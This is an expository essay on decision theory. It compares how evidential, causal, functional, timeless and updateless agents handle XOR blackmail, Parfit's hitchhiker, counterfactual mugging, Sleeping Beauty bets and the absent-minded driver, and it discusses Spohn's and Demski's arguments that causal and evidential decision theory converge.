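Yudkowsky and Soares take one such case, XOR blackmail, from an earlier paper by Soares and Fallenstein. ("XOR" is a logician's term for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out what she would do if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

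- The house has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains all this. Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the letter has arrived.

An evidential agent pays because, given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has termites and loses $1,000,000. A causal agent refuses because her choice doesn't affect whether she has termites, and refusing saves $1,000. A functional agent also refuses. She reasons that if her decision function had a different output on reading the letter, this would change whether the predictor sends it but not whether the house has termites.

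If the risk of termites is 1%, the two policies have these average costs:

Pay on receiving the letter: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

If ten of a thousand homeowners have termites and all thousand are disposed to pay, the predictor sends 990 letters and collects $990,000. If all are disposed to refuse, he sends ten letters and collects nothing. The same ten houses have termites in both cases.

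People who pay after getting the letter lose far less than people who refuse, because the payers have sound houses and the refusers have termites. An evidential theorist could point to this difference, much as one-boxers point to their million. But in Newcomb's problem, being disposed to take one box leads the predictor to put money in the box, whereas being disposed to pay here only leads the predictor to send letters to people whose houses are fine.

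### Updating before or after intervening

The letter is a common effect of the termites and the homeowner's decision. Learning about a common effect can make its causes informative about each other even if they were independent before. In the simplified pavement example, rain and the sprinkler are independent, but someone who sees a wet pavement and then learns that the sprinkler was off can conclude that it rained. Similarly, someone who has the letter and learns that the homeowner will refuse can conclude that there are termites.

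Intervening on her output doesn't settle what she should do, because the answer depends on when she takes the letter into account. Suppose that before the letter arrives, she thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse. The letter then has a 50% chance of arriving whether or not there are termites, so it is no evidence about them, and her credence in termites stays at 1%.

If she updates on the letter and then intervenes on her output, she keeps the 1% chance of termites and recomputes whether the letter comes. Paying has an expected cost of $10,990 and refusing has an expected cost of $10,000, so she refuses. If she intervenes and then updates, she imagines a world in which her output is "pay" and the letter comes only if the house has no termites. Since the letter has come, she is certain that she has no termites. The same steps with "refuse" make her certain that she has them. Paying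 now costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so she pays, even though she has cut every arrow into her output.

A causal agent gets the same answer whether she updates on her observations before or after supposing an act, since she can't have observed any effect of an act she hasn't performed yet. A timeless agent who follows the 2010 procedure recomputes whether the letter is sent but holds fixed whether there are termites, so she refuses to pay.

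Causal and functional agents who refuse to pay still disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent thinks the letter would have come anyway and she would have termites and be $1,000 poorer, which would mean that a predictor who never makes mistakes had made one. The functional agent thinks the predictor would not have sent the letter.

The tickle defence doesn't help the evidential agent here, since the correlation comes from the letter and not from desires she has failed to notice. Conditioning on the output of her computation doesn't help either. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a ratifiability test also fails, because even an agent who expects to pay will think that refusing would mean she has termites. She refuses only if she assigns zero probability to paying and so can't evaluate it.

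Before the letter arrives, though, the evidential agent would spend up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. An *updateless* evidential agent refuses without binding herself. She conditions on a policy of paying or refusing, but not on the letter, and the chance of termites is 1% given either policy. The evidential agent's mistake, if it is one, therefore depends on her conditioning on both the letter and her decision.

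### A proof in place of the letter

*Operationalizing FDT* describes a version that replaces the letter with a proof. Someone proves early in life, before she has heard of updateless reasoning, that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. She also finds that whether she dies doesn't depend on whether she burns the money.

According to the post, the agent keeps the $10 if she cuts the arrows into her output and forgets what lies downstream of it, but burns the money if she forgets what lies downstream without cutting the arrows. So an updateless evidential agent can still disagree with a timeless one, because ignoring her observations doesn't remove something she has proved.

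This verdict seems to depend on how she draws the graph. Whether the statement "exactly one of these will happen" is true depends partly on whether she burns the money. If the statement has its own node downstream of her output, she forgets it under either rule and keeps the $10. The post instead seems to treat the proof as a correlation between burning the money and surviving, and she doesn't forget that correlation.

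We might also reject the example, since it is hard to see how anyone could prove such a statement unless burning the money had some influence on her death. In the termite case, a trustworthy predictor provides the connection, but the post holds that evidential and functional agents shouldn't update on observations such as his letter. The post doesn't present this answer as fully satisfactory, because our judgement about what is right in an imaginable case perhaps shouldn't depend on whether the case is possible.

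If we accept the example, the agent has two possible reasons to keep the money. She might have committed to keeping it before she found the proof, or she might hold that burning a banknote doesn't keep anyone alive. Most people would probably give the second reason, which is also open to someone who had always known the proof. But it is awkward for a timeless agent, because she has to imagine burning the money and dying soon anyway, which she has proved will not happen. Yudkowsky criticised the causal agent in Newcomb's problem for imagining a world that he could know to be impossible.

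### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Evidential agents pay in XOR blackmail, which makes EDT look bad. They refuse to pay in Derek Parfit's case of the traveller rescued from the desert, where paying seems right. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver asks for $1,000 and can't enforce the deal, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller will keep her word. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

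Once she is in the city, a causal agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An evidential agent agrees, because she conditions on being there. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave them both behind. If the driver is equally good at recognising people who will pay and people who won't, the average losses are:

Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

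In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that timeless decision theory (TDT) solves but evidential and causal decision theory do not. A timeless agent pays because her rescue depends on the output of her decision algorithm.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B only when she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Suppose the agent sees $1,000,000 in box B. A causal agent takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An evidential agent also takes both, because the contents are already visible and so the choice is no longer evidence about them.

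A functional agent takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw box B empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected values of her possible outputs on seeing a full box are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

She would take both boxes if box B were empty, so q is 1, and the values are $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. When she calculates the value of taking both, she gives most of the weight to a situation in which the million dollars isn't there, even though she is looking at it. A timeless agent should also take one box, because she recomputes the contents of box B just as she recomputes whether she is rescued.

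Many people want to pay the driver but take both boxes when both are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the stories affect people's judgement, since the first makes dying in the desert vivid while the second draws attention to the extra $1,000. Failing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. But when Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed after some discussion that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent. Few of them were therefore following EDT, even though EDT also recommends taking one box in the ordinary problem.

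Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an evidential agent would pay not to see the boxes. If she could put on a blindfold before the predictor studied her, she would face the ordinary problem and expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. It seems odd that free, accurate information should make a rational agent expect to do worse. An evidential theorist can answer that the blindfold changes what the predictor does, so the loss doesn't come from the information alone.

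### Does paying give up a sure gain?

The natural objection to paying the driver is that the agent is already in the city and gives up $1,000 for nothing. Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, with a victim who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions very well but not perfectly, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again. Under FDT, he refuses because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't among his options.

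Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar problem in which paying costs $1,000 and refusing leads to the release of information that would cost the victim $1,000,000. Causal and evidential agents both pay. If the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of people who would refuse, then a policy of refusing costs $900 on average. A functional agent therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and the knowledge that she is one of the mistakes. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, which doesn't fit their own calculation.)

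Schwarz also objects that when FDT evaluates refusing, nearly all the value comes from situations in which the victim never receives a threat and so has nothing to refuse. Ordinarily, supposing that someone refuses a threat means supposing that he receives one and refuses it. FDT's defenders can reply that the victim is evaluating his output for a certain input, which a predictor can take into account even if the input never occurs. This makes the calculation coherent, but it means that FDT does not evaluate acts in the ordinary sense.

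He also questions whether functional agents really do better. They are less likely to be blackmailed, but a causal agent does better than a functional agent once both are blackmailed. An engineer who wanted an agent that resists blackmail could keep CDT and make the agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying. A sense of honour could likewise make a causal agent pay the driver. This is a good practical alternative, but it changes what the agent wants, so it doesn't settle what an agent who cares only about money should do.

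Soares denies that the hitchhiker gives up a sure gain. He thinks the objection depends on "I am in the city and don't pay" being possible for her, when a driver who predicts accurately would have ruled it out. For comparison, he imagines someone who may choose a cookie or a bonk on the head, but who learns from the description of the problem that she will choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would contradict the description, so she can't compare her options until she knows what would happen if she took it. The hitchhiker does know what would happen if she didn't pay, because the driver leaves people in the desert if they won't pay.

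Real drivers make mistakes, so Soares divides the problem into cases. If the driver has reasoned badly, everyone agrees the hitchhiker shouldn't pay. If the driver has reasoned correctly, not paying would have left her in the desert. He says the leading theories agree on how to combine these cases, so any disagreement must be about what to do when the driver is accurate.

In a discussion with Soares, Joe Carlsmith suggested how someone might resist this. The agent is already in the city, so she could reason that if she doesn't pay, the driver must have made a mistake, and in that case not paying is right. Soares answers that the agent is treating the driver's accuracy as something she controls. An evidential agent does reason this way, keeping her own location fixed and letting the driver's accuracy vary with her choice, whereas Soares keeps the accuracy fixed and lets her location vary.

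Soares's reply shows that the phrase "sure gain" assumes that the agent's location stays fixed, but it doesn't show that she ought to let her location vary in her reasoning. She can see the city around her and has much weaker evidence about how well the driver reasons. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time, it is also possible for her to be in the city and not pay.

The bomb case makes the difficulty clearer. Some commenters avoided it by supposing that the predictor's simulation saw an empty box. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* rules this out by stipulating that the predictor forecast what the agent would do if she saw a bomb. A functional agent then takes the box with the bomb, and to defend her, Soares has to hold the predictor's accuracy fixed even though she is seeing one of its rare mistakes.

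### A coin that no decision affects

Counterfactual mugging, a problem due to Vladimir Nesov, tests whether evidential agents go wrong in the hitchhiker and transparent-boxes problems because they condition instead of intervening. In this problem, the agent's observation is independent of her decision. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the money.

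Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, she loses $100 by paying and gains nothing. A causal agent therefore keeps her money, and so does an evidential agent, since paying is no evidence that the coin landed heads. A timeless agent who follows the 2010 procedure also keeps it. Her output affects the prediction but not the coin, so she holds the coin fixed at tails, where the prediction makes no difference to what she receives. A functional agent pays, because she doesn't condition on how the coin landed.

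The full comparison is as follows, with updateless EDT choosing a policy by conditioning on it before any observations:

| | XOR blackmail | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes, both full | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Doesn't pay | Two boxes | Doesn't pay |
| CDT | Refuses | Doesn't pay | Two boxes | Doesn't pay |
| TDT (2010) | Refuses | Pays | One box | Doesn't pay |
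| FDT | Refuses | Pays | One box | Pays |
| Updateless EDT | Refuses | Pays | One box | Pays |

FDT and updateless EDT agree in every column, although FDT agents intervene on an output and updateless EDT agents condition. TDT agents also intervene on an output, but they disagree with FDT agents about counterfactual mugging. Whether to update on observations is therefore a separate question from whether to condition or intervene.

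*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* reaches a similar conclusion about the transparent boxes. It writes FDT's expected utility as E[U | do(decision rule)], which doesn't condition on what the agent has seen, whereas the formulas for EDT and CDT do. Once an evidential agent has seen the prediction, her decision gives her no further evidence about it. An updateless causal agent who intervened on her decision rule would take one box, as FDT does, because the prediction depends on that rule. So FDT's notion of logical dependence isn't needed to explain one-boxing here. That notion matters in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where intervening on the agent's own physical rule would leave the copy's rule unchanged.

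In the counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent gives up money for the sake of a prize she could have received only on heads, though she knows the coin landed tails. Paying makes sense if she cares as much about how she would have fared on heads as about what actually happens to her. If she cares only about the actual outcome, she has no such reason to pay, though she would have agreed to if the predictor had asked her before the toss.

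The predictor could also replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even, and ask for the money after the agent has worked out the digit. *Operationalizing FDT* concludes that its version of FDT would not pay in this logical mugging. The agent forgets logical facts that depend on her output, but the digit doesn't depend on it. To pay, she would also have to follow the policy she would have chosen before calculating the digit, and so give weight to a possibility she now knows is contradictory.

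### Counting the same evidence twice

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember the first waking. Suppose she accepts the *self-indication assumption*, under which a person should think herself more likely to exist where there are more observers in her position. When she wakes, she then gives tails a probability of 2/3 and heads 1/3.

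At each waking, someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses y dollars if it landed heads. An evidential agent treats her choice as near-certain evidence that she makes the same choice at any other waking, so accepting means winning twice on tails:

2/3 × 2 × $1 − 1/3 × $y = $(4 − y)/3

She accepts whenever y is less than 4, so she bets at odds of up to 4:1. But the coin lands tails in only half of the experiments, so her average result is

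1/2 × 2 × $1 − 1/2 × $y = $(2 − y)/2,

which is negative when y is above 2. At y = 3, she expects to gain about 33 cents and actually loses an average of 50 cents per experiment. She counts the extra waking once when she raises her credence in tails and again when she adds up the winnings.

She could avoid this either by keeping her credence at 1/2 or by counting only the bet in front of her, as a causal agent does:

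| Highest odds she accepts on tails | Credence in tails 1/2 | Credence in tails 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| EDT | 2:1 | 4:1 |

The profitable limit is 2:1, so the self-indication assumption suits a causal agent and harms an evidential one.

An opponent can use this error to guarantee that Beauty loses money. On Sunday, before the toss, he offers her a bet in which she wins $2.50 on heads and loses $2.40 on tails. She accepts because the coin is fair. At each waking he offers the bet above with y = 3, and she accepts that too. If the coin lands heads, she wins $2.50 and loses $3, for a net loss of $0.50. If it lands tails, she loses $2.40 and wins $2, for a net loss of $0.40.

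*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the combination against this kind of argument, which it traces to Briggs (2010) and a 2024 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. It holds that such objections usually come from a perspective it calls "pragmatism". We can separate what Beauty should believe from how she should bet, since more money depends on tails than on heads, but that doesn't explain why she should use a credence of 2/3 in a calculation that already counts both wakings.

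The *anthropic decision theory tech report* from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tries to avoid the choice of credence by looking for the right decision directly, without assigning probabilities to being one observer or another. Schwarz suggests that in a related version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, even the right credence may depend on one's decision theory. If the coin lands tails, Beauty will form her credence in the same way on both days, and EDT and CDT may evaluate her choice of method differently.

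An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) and has a credence of 2/3 also bets at up to 4:1, because her output determines her bet at every waking. Forgetting what she knows about the effects of her output doesn't correct this, since her output affects neither the coin nor the number of wakings. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, she would use her probabilities from before the experiment and treat waking up only as an input, which gives the correct 2:1. The double counting therefore comes from combining FDT with credences that already take her waking into account.

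The same error can arise without memory loss if the agent has many copies and cares about all of them. Suppose each copy gives a mathematical claim a 50% chance of being true and checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. One copy's calculator shows "true", so she updates to odds of 99:1. She then reasons that 99 times as many copies will see this result if the claim is true than if it is false, and that they will all bet as she does. She therefore accepts odds of up to 99 × 99, or 9,801:1, although the calculator's result supports only 99:1.

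Ignoring observations would fix this, but updating on proofs can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent wants to bet that two independent claims are both true, and gives each a 50% chance. Half of her copies try to prove one claim and half try the other, and each succeeds if her claim is true. An agent who has proved her claim now gives a 50% chance that both are true. But all the copies can bet if both claims are true, and only half can if one is false, so she accepts odds of up to 2:1 when only 1:1 is profitable. *Operationalizing FDT* allows agents to update on logical arguments to some extent, but doesn't settle how much of that updating they should also give up.

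## Arguments that causal decision theory converges with the others

In many of these cases, causal agents do badly because they treat an earlier prediction as fixed when they choose. Some writers blame the causal graph the agents are given, or how little the agents know about themselves, and think a better-informed causal agent would agree with one of the rival theories. They disagree about which one. Some argue that the causal agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem, while Abram Demski argues that the evidential agent would take two.

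### Putting the decision in the graph

Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he came to find the complaint that predictors reward irrationality self-pitying.

Spohn distinguishes an act from the decision behind it, meaning the whole state of mind (beliefs, desires and the resulting intention) that produces the act. He uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle to show why the distinction matters. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and the reward doesn't depend on whether she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't sincerely intend to. Spohn replies that she can if she really decides before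 midnight, which includes refusing to reconsider. Her decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

Eells drew Newcomb's problem with an unknown factor that influences both the agent's decision and the prediction. Knowing her own decision screens off that factor, so the agent takes both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision is itself the common cause, with ordinary causal arrows to the act and the prediction. Deciding to take only one box therefore leads the predictor to fill it.

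He compares two stories about smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees with other causal theorists that a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, he argues that a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the second story. Because he still accepts smoking in the first story, he denies that he has become an evidential theorist.

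The difficult step is getting back to an ordinary graph, which has no node for the decision. Removing a common cause from a graph requires adding an arrow between its effects to preserve their correlation. The arrow would normally run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. But CDT deletes arrows into acts, so the correlation would disappear. Spohn therefore stipulates that the arrow runs from the act to the prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow" and says that it stands for the hidden common cause, not for backward causation. He argues that if the prediction came after the act, the arrow would run from the act to the prediction and so survive, and that the timing shouldn't matter when the causal structure is otherwise the same.

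Adding the decision to the graph improves the description of the problem, but the shadow arrow changes the theory. A causal theorist can accept Spohn's fuller graph and still ask what would happen if the agent decided on one box and then took both. She would be $1,000 richer. Spohn excludes that question by making the prediction vary with the act, which amounts to intervening on the decision rather than on the act. TDT makes a similar move but extends it to cases that Spohn's argument doesn't cover. Spohn treats the decision as a physical state in one person's head, so it can influence a predictor who studies her but not an exact copy of her light-years away, and his argument gives her no reason to cooperate with the copy.

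The decision also has to come before the prediction. In the toxin puzzle the agent hears the offer in time, but in Newcomb's problem she may learn about the boxes only when she is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that she discovers this by deliberating. People likewise believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and it does seem weak, because an agent who is still undecided has no earlier commitment to discover, and nothing she decides now can cause a prediction that has already been made.

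### Timeless decision theory as an extension of CDT

A proposal on an online forum presents TDT as a *conservative extension* of CDT. In logic, this is a theory that adds new vocabulary to an old one without changing what the old theory implies in its own terms. The proposal adds links between agents who would act alike given the same beliefs. An agent considering an act supposes that everyone linked to her performs it too, then works out the effects. If nobody is linked to her, she does what CDT recommends. With these links, she gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but according to the proposal, counterfactual mugging needs different machinery.

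Some people in the discussion thought CDT didn't need extending. Its formula uses P(o | do(a)) but doesn't specify how to get that probability. They argued that if a perfect predictor's forecast can't differ from the act, a causal graph in which the two can differ misdescribes the problem. One participant imagined several copies of a learning program, each wired to its own robot arm. Because the arms always move in unison, each copy would learn that it controls all of them, and it would need extra data to conclude that it controlled only one.

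Other participants answered that arrows in a causal graph have to follow physical causation, and that an act can't cause an earlier prediction. The standard causal graph already includes the correlation between act and prediction, and CDT deletes it on purpose.

This answer seems right about CDT as its founders understood it. CDT already gives a verdict on Newcomb's problem, and the extension reverses it, so the extension is not conservative in the logician's sense. A causal theorist could avoid the conflict by counting as an effect anything that would be different if the agent chose differently. The rule would stay the same, but no one could apply it to Newcomb's problem without first settling what would be different, which was the original dispute.

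### A theorem about self-knowledge

Demski tried to close the gap by giving the agent more knowledge of herself. His theorem concerns *mixed strategies*, in which an agent assigns a probability to each act and leaves the rest to chance. Let D be her strategy and A her act. He assumes that:

1. She knows D when she evaluates her acts, which is a form of ratifiability.
2. D is the only direct cause of A, so anything else that is correlated with the chance element must be an effect of her act.
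3. Every act has at least some small probability ε, so that she can condition on it.
4. An act gets a probability above ε only if it has the highest expected utility by her own theory.

Under these assumptions, CDT and EDT permit exactly the same strategies. To see why, let h be the state of everything that her act does not affect. Once she knows the only direct cause of her act, the act itself can tell her nothing more about h:

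P(h | A = a, D) = P(h | D)

EDT uses the left-hand side and CDT the right-hand side, and the two calculations are otherwise the same. Every act therefore has the same expected utility under both theories, so by the fourth assumption they allow the same strategies. The proof is a version of the tickle defence, with knowledge of the strategy in place of knowledge of a craving.

Suppose that each act in Newcomb's problem must have a probability of at least 1%. The predictor knows the agent's strategy but not which act will result from it, and he fills box B if she is more likely than not to take it alone. If she knows her own strategy, she knows whether the box is full, whichever act results. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more under either theory. Both theories therefore rule out taking one box with probability 99% and permit taking both with probability 99%. Under the permitted strategy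 box B is empty, so she earns $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. CDT and EDT thus agree under Demski's theorem because the evidential agent also takes two boxes.

The agent would do far better if she compared strategies instead of acts. Taking one box with probability 99% earns $1,000,010 on average, while taking both with that probability earns $990. Demski saw that comparing strategies would undo his result, because the two theories can disagree about the value of a strategy even when they agree about acts. He replied that an agent who already knows her strategy can't also condition on having a different one, though he later described this reasoning as much too fast.

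The reply matters a great deal for whether EDT can become TDT. Demski notes that knowing the strategy is rather like knowing the output of one's own algorithm. Logical EDT recommends one-boxing to an agent who doesn't yet know that output. His theorem describes what she would prefer after finding out, so it doesn't bring logical EDT and CDT together. Spohn, by contrast, holds that an agent's beliefs about what she will do play no part in forming her intention. Spohn's causal agent, who takes one box, and Demski's evidential agent, who takes two, thus start from opposite assumptions about what a person can know while she deliberates.

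Demski also tried to weaken the first assumption, so that an agent need know her strategy only approximately, provided that her choices vary smoothly with her beliefs. Her act is then weak evidence about whatever shaped the strategy, and the difference between the two theories' estimates shrinks as her knowledge improves. She doesn't need a coin or dice to randomize either. If Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob, who is good at predicting her, then as soon as she expects to play rock she fears that he will play paper, so she leans towards scissors, and then fears rock. Her uncertainty about her next move serves as a mixed strategy. In Newcomb's problem, however, her knowledge of her strategy must be very accurate, because a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a full box is enough to keep an evidential agent taking only one box.

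### Betting against one's own estimates

The theorem shows that self-knowledge can make the theories agree, but not that a causal agent is irrational if her estimates differ from EDT's. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (Demski 2018) supports that further claim with a principle about learning, which is that an agent's estimates should not contain errors she could systematically correct. If she keeps performing an act, what she expects from it should not keep differing from what she gets.

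His example is an unfair game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before replying and always wins. The agent would get 1 for winning and gets 0 for losing. Demski's causal agent treats the winning move as already settled, though she doesn't know which it is. She comes to expect 1/2 from heads and 1/2 from tails, and she gets 0 every time. If she could also sit out and receive 1/4, an evidential agent would do so, while she would go on playing for the imaginary 1/2. (Demski's text has the evidential agent chasing the 1/2, evidently a slip.)

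Most causal theorists would say that she has drawn the wrong causal graph, because an opponent who sees her move is reacting to it. Demski agrees that her suppositions are at fault. But if the opponent instead predicted her move perfectly and replied in advance, there is no causal arrow to add, and a causal theorist has to defend the 1/2.

Demski sketched a way to make such an agent lose money for certain, and later confirmed that this can be done. The bookmaker has her bet and move in a single act, then offers a second bet after she has moved. He could, for instance, sell her a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if she wins the round. She values it at 50 cents whichever move she makes, so she buys it. After moving, she knows that the opponent will have the winning reply, so she sells the ticket back for a cent and loses 39 cents overall. Oesterheld and Conitzer's box buyer has the same problem,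 since his estimate when he buys conflicts with his estimate at another time.

The argument works only for acts that the agent sometimes performs. A causal agent who always takes both of Newcomb's boxes can believe anything about the result of taking one, because a bet conditional on an act she never performs is never settled. Likewise, in XOR blackmail, causal and evidential agents each correctly predict the result of their own act and disagree only about the other act. Demski calls this a major caveat. He could require every agent to try every act occasionally, but he gives no independent reason for a causal theorist to accept this requirement.

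### Predictors who foresee the coin

The second assumption fails if a predictor can foresee how the agent's random choice will turn out. In the case called Death in Damascus, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city he will be in and will be waiting there. Suppose the man values survival at 1,000 and the journey at -1.

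If Death can predict the agent's strategy but not the result of a coin toss, evidential and causal decision theory both let the agent toss a coin, which gives him about an even chance of surviving. If Death can predict the toss as well, the theories disagree. The evidential agent sees that he will die in either city, so he stays to avoid the journey. The causal agent prefers whichever option he expects not to take, and settles only when his probability of fleeing is 49.95% and he values both options at 499.5. He still dies, and about half the time he travels to Aleppo first.

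A perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same effect. An evidential agent takes one box even if she knows her strategy, because her act still provides evidence about the prediction that her strategy did not.

Demski proposed a "law of logical causality" to restore agreement between the theories. Under this law, an agent must treat an event as an effect of her act if conditioning on the event changes the probability she assigns to the act. The man in Damascus then treats Death's location as an effect of his choice and stays at home, and the agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box. Demski argues in its defence that agents learn what causes what by experimenting. If a predictor always foresees an agent's random experiments, she will find box B full whenever she takes it alone, and she will naturally conclude that taking it alone fills it.

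This resembles Spohn's shadow arrow, because CDT reaches the evidential verdict only after someone adds an arrow from the act to an earlier event. It also proves too much. At the troll's bridge, the agent's act is evidence about whether her logic is consistent, so Demski's law would require her to treat that consistency as an effect of crossing. Demski agreed with a reader that this seems to get her into trouble.

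### Why Demski withdrew his support

Demski had concluded that there is only one notion of "what would happen if I did this", which CDT and EDT agents both reach with enough introspection. An agent using this notion tends to two-box against realistic, imperfect predictors and to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. He thought updateless reasoning, bargaining and other tools should deal with those problems separately.

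Demski had been prepared to dismiss any idea of causation that agents couldn't learn by experimenting, but XOR blackmail made him less confident. If the blackmailer foresaw their choices, homeowners who experimented after getting the letter would find no termites whenever they paid and termites whenever they refused. Yet it still seems plain that paying has no effect on termites. Demski could not say where that knowledge of causation comes from, or whether to trust it, but he accepted the case as a counterexample in spirit to his view.

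Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor then undermined the assumption that every act has a nonzero probability. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, his later account, explains that nobody outside the predictor's simulation ever sees a full box and takes both. An agent that learns from experience might be built to take both boxes when it sees a full one, but occasionally experiment with taking one. It would see a full box only when it was about to experiment, so it would become almost certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full one, although it is designed to take both. Its estimate of what two-boxing would bring could be anything, because experience never tests it. A designer could therefore make the agent take one box or two by giving it the right belief.

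Demski also came to doubt that he could leave updateless reasoning for later. In his betting argument, he objects that CDT values the same thing differently at different times. But both CDT and EDT do that in other problems, such as those where agents would pay to commit themselves in advance. He saw no reason to object to only one form of this inconsistency. If all forms count against a theory, the argument supports updateless decision theory (UDT) over both CDT and EDT.

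### Choosing without knowing which copy one is

*CDT=EDT=UDT* extends the two-way equation to three theories, building on a result by Jessica Taylor. In her framework, an agent may face the same decision several times without remembering the earlier occasions, so she has to estimate which occasion this is. Taylor showed that a causal agent can follow the best updateless policy if she makes that estimate using the self-indication assumption, as Sleeping Beauty did. Caspar Oesterheld found a parallel result for evidential agents who use the self-sampling assumption. They keep the probability of each possible history unchanged and divide it equally among their instances in that history.

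The standard illustration is an absent-minded driver. He passes two identical exits and can't tell whether he has already passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability p each time, his average result is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3.

Each history that reaches the second exit contains two instances of the evidential driver, and each instance gets half of that history's probability. When he adds up the value over all the instances, the halves sum to the history's full probability, so he gets 4p − 3p² again and chooses p = 2/3.

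A driver who follows causal decision theory treats his probability p of driving on at the other exit as fixed. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds that he is at the first exit rather than the second are 1 to p. Driving on then has an expected value of (4 − 2p)/(1 + p), and leaving has an expected value of 4p/(1 + p). These are equal when p is 2/3, which is also the best policy, so a driver who is following that policy has no reason to depart from it.

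Wei Dai pointed out that the causal driver may never reach the best policy. If the payoffs are changed to 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both, the best policy is to drive on. But a causal driver who is disposed always to leave is certain that he is at the first exit, since he would never reach the second. He expects that if he drove on, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. The evidential driver supposes that he makes the same choice at both exits, so he drives on and gets 2.

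Dai therefore replaced the equation with a ranking. The causal agent can fail to coordinate even with instances of herself that see what she sees. The evidential agent can coordinate with those instances, but not with instances that see something different. The original version of UDT probably can in some cases, but other cases seem to need a later version that chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose one copy sees a red light and the other a green one, and both win a prize only if they press different buttons. A policy that assigns a different button to each colour solves this. *CDT=EDT=UDT* now includes Dai's correction, and Demski no longer endorses the direction it recommended, though he stands by most of its observations.

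The Sleeping Beauty bets follow the same pattern, since a credence of 2/3 suited a causal agent and 1/2 suited an evidential one. But the theories then agree only if what Beauty should believe about the coin depends on how she makes decisions, which is a serious drawback. The driver's two instances also want the same outcome, unlike two selfish copies in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Two common frameworks

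Expressing several theories in one formal framework can show how much of this disagreement depends on how the problem is described. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers an agent who acts repeatedly and sees the result each time. A hidden state s, such as a predictor's forecast or a parasite, influences both her acts and what she observes. For a single decision, EDT and CDT differ only over whether her act counts as evidence about s.

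Over a series of decisions, EDT splits into two theories. One treats only the next act as evidence about the hidden state, and the other treats the agent's whole future policy as evidence. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. For a fee, a doctor can test for it and remove it. An agent who may later meet a kitten reasons as follows:

| | Sees the doctor? | Pets the kitten? |
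|---|---|---|
| EDT, next act as evidence | Yes | No |
| EDT, whole policy as evidence | No | No |
| CDT | Yes | Yes |

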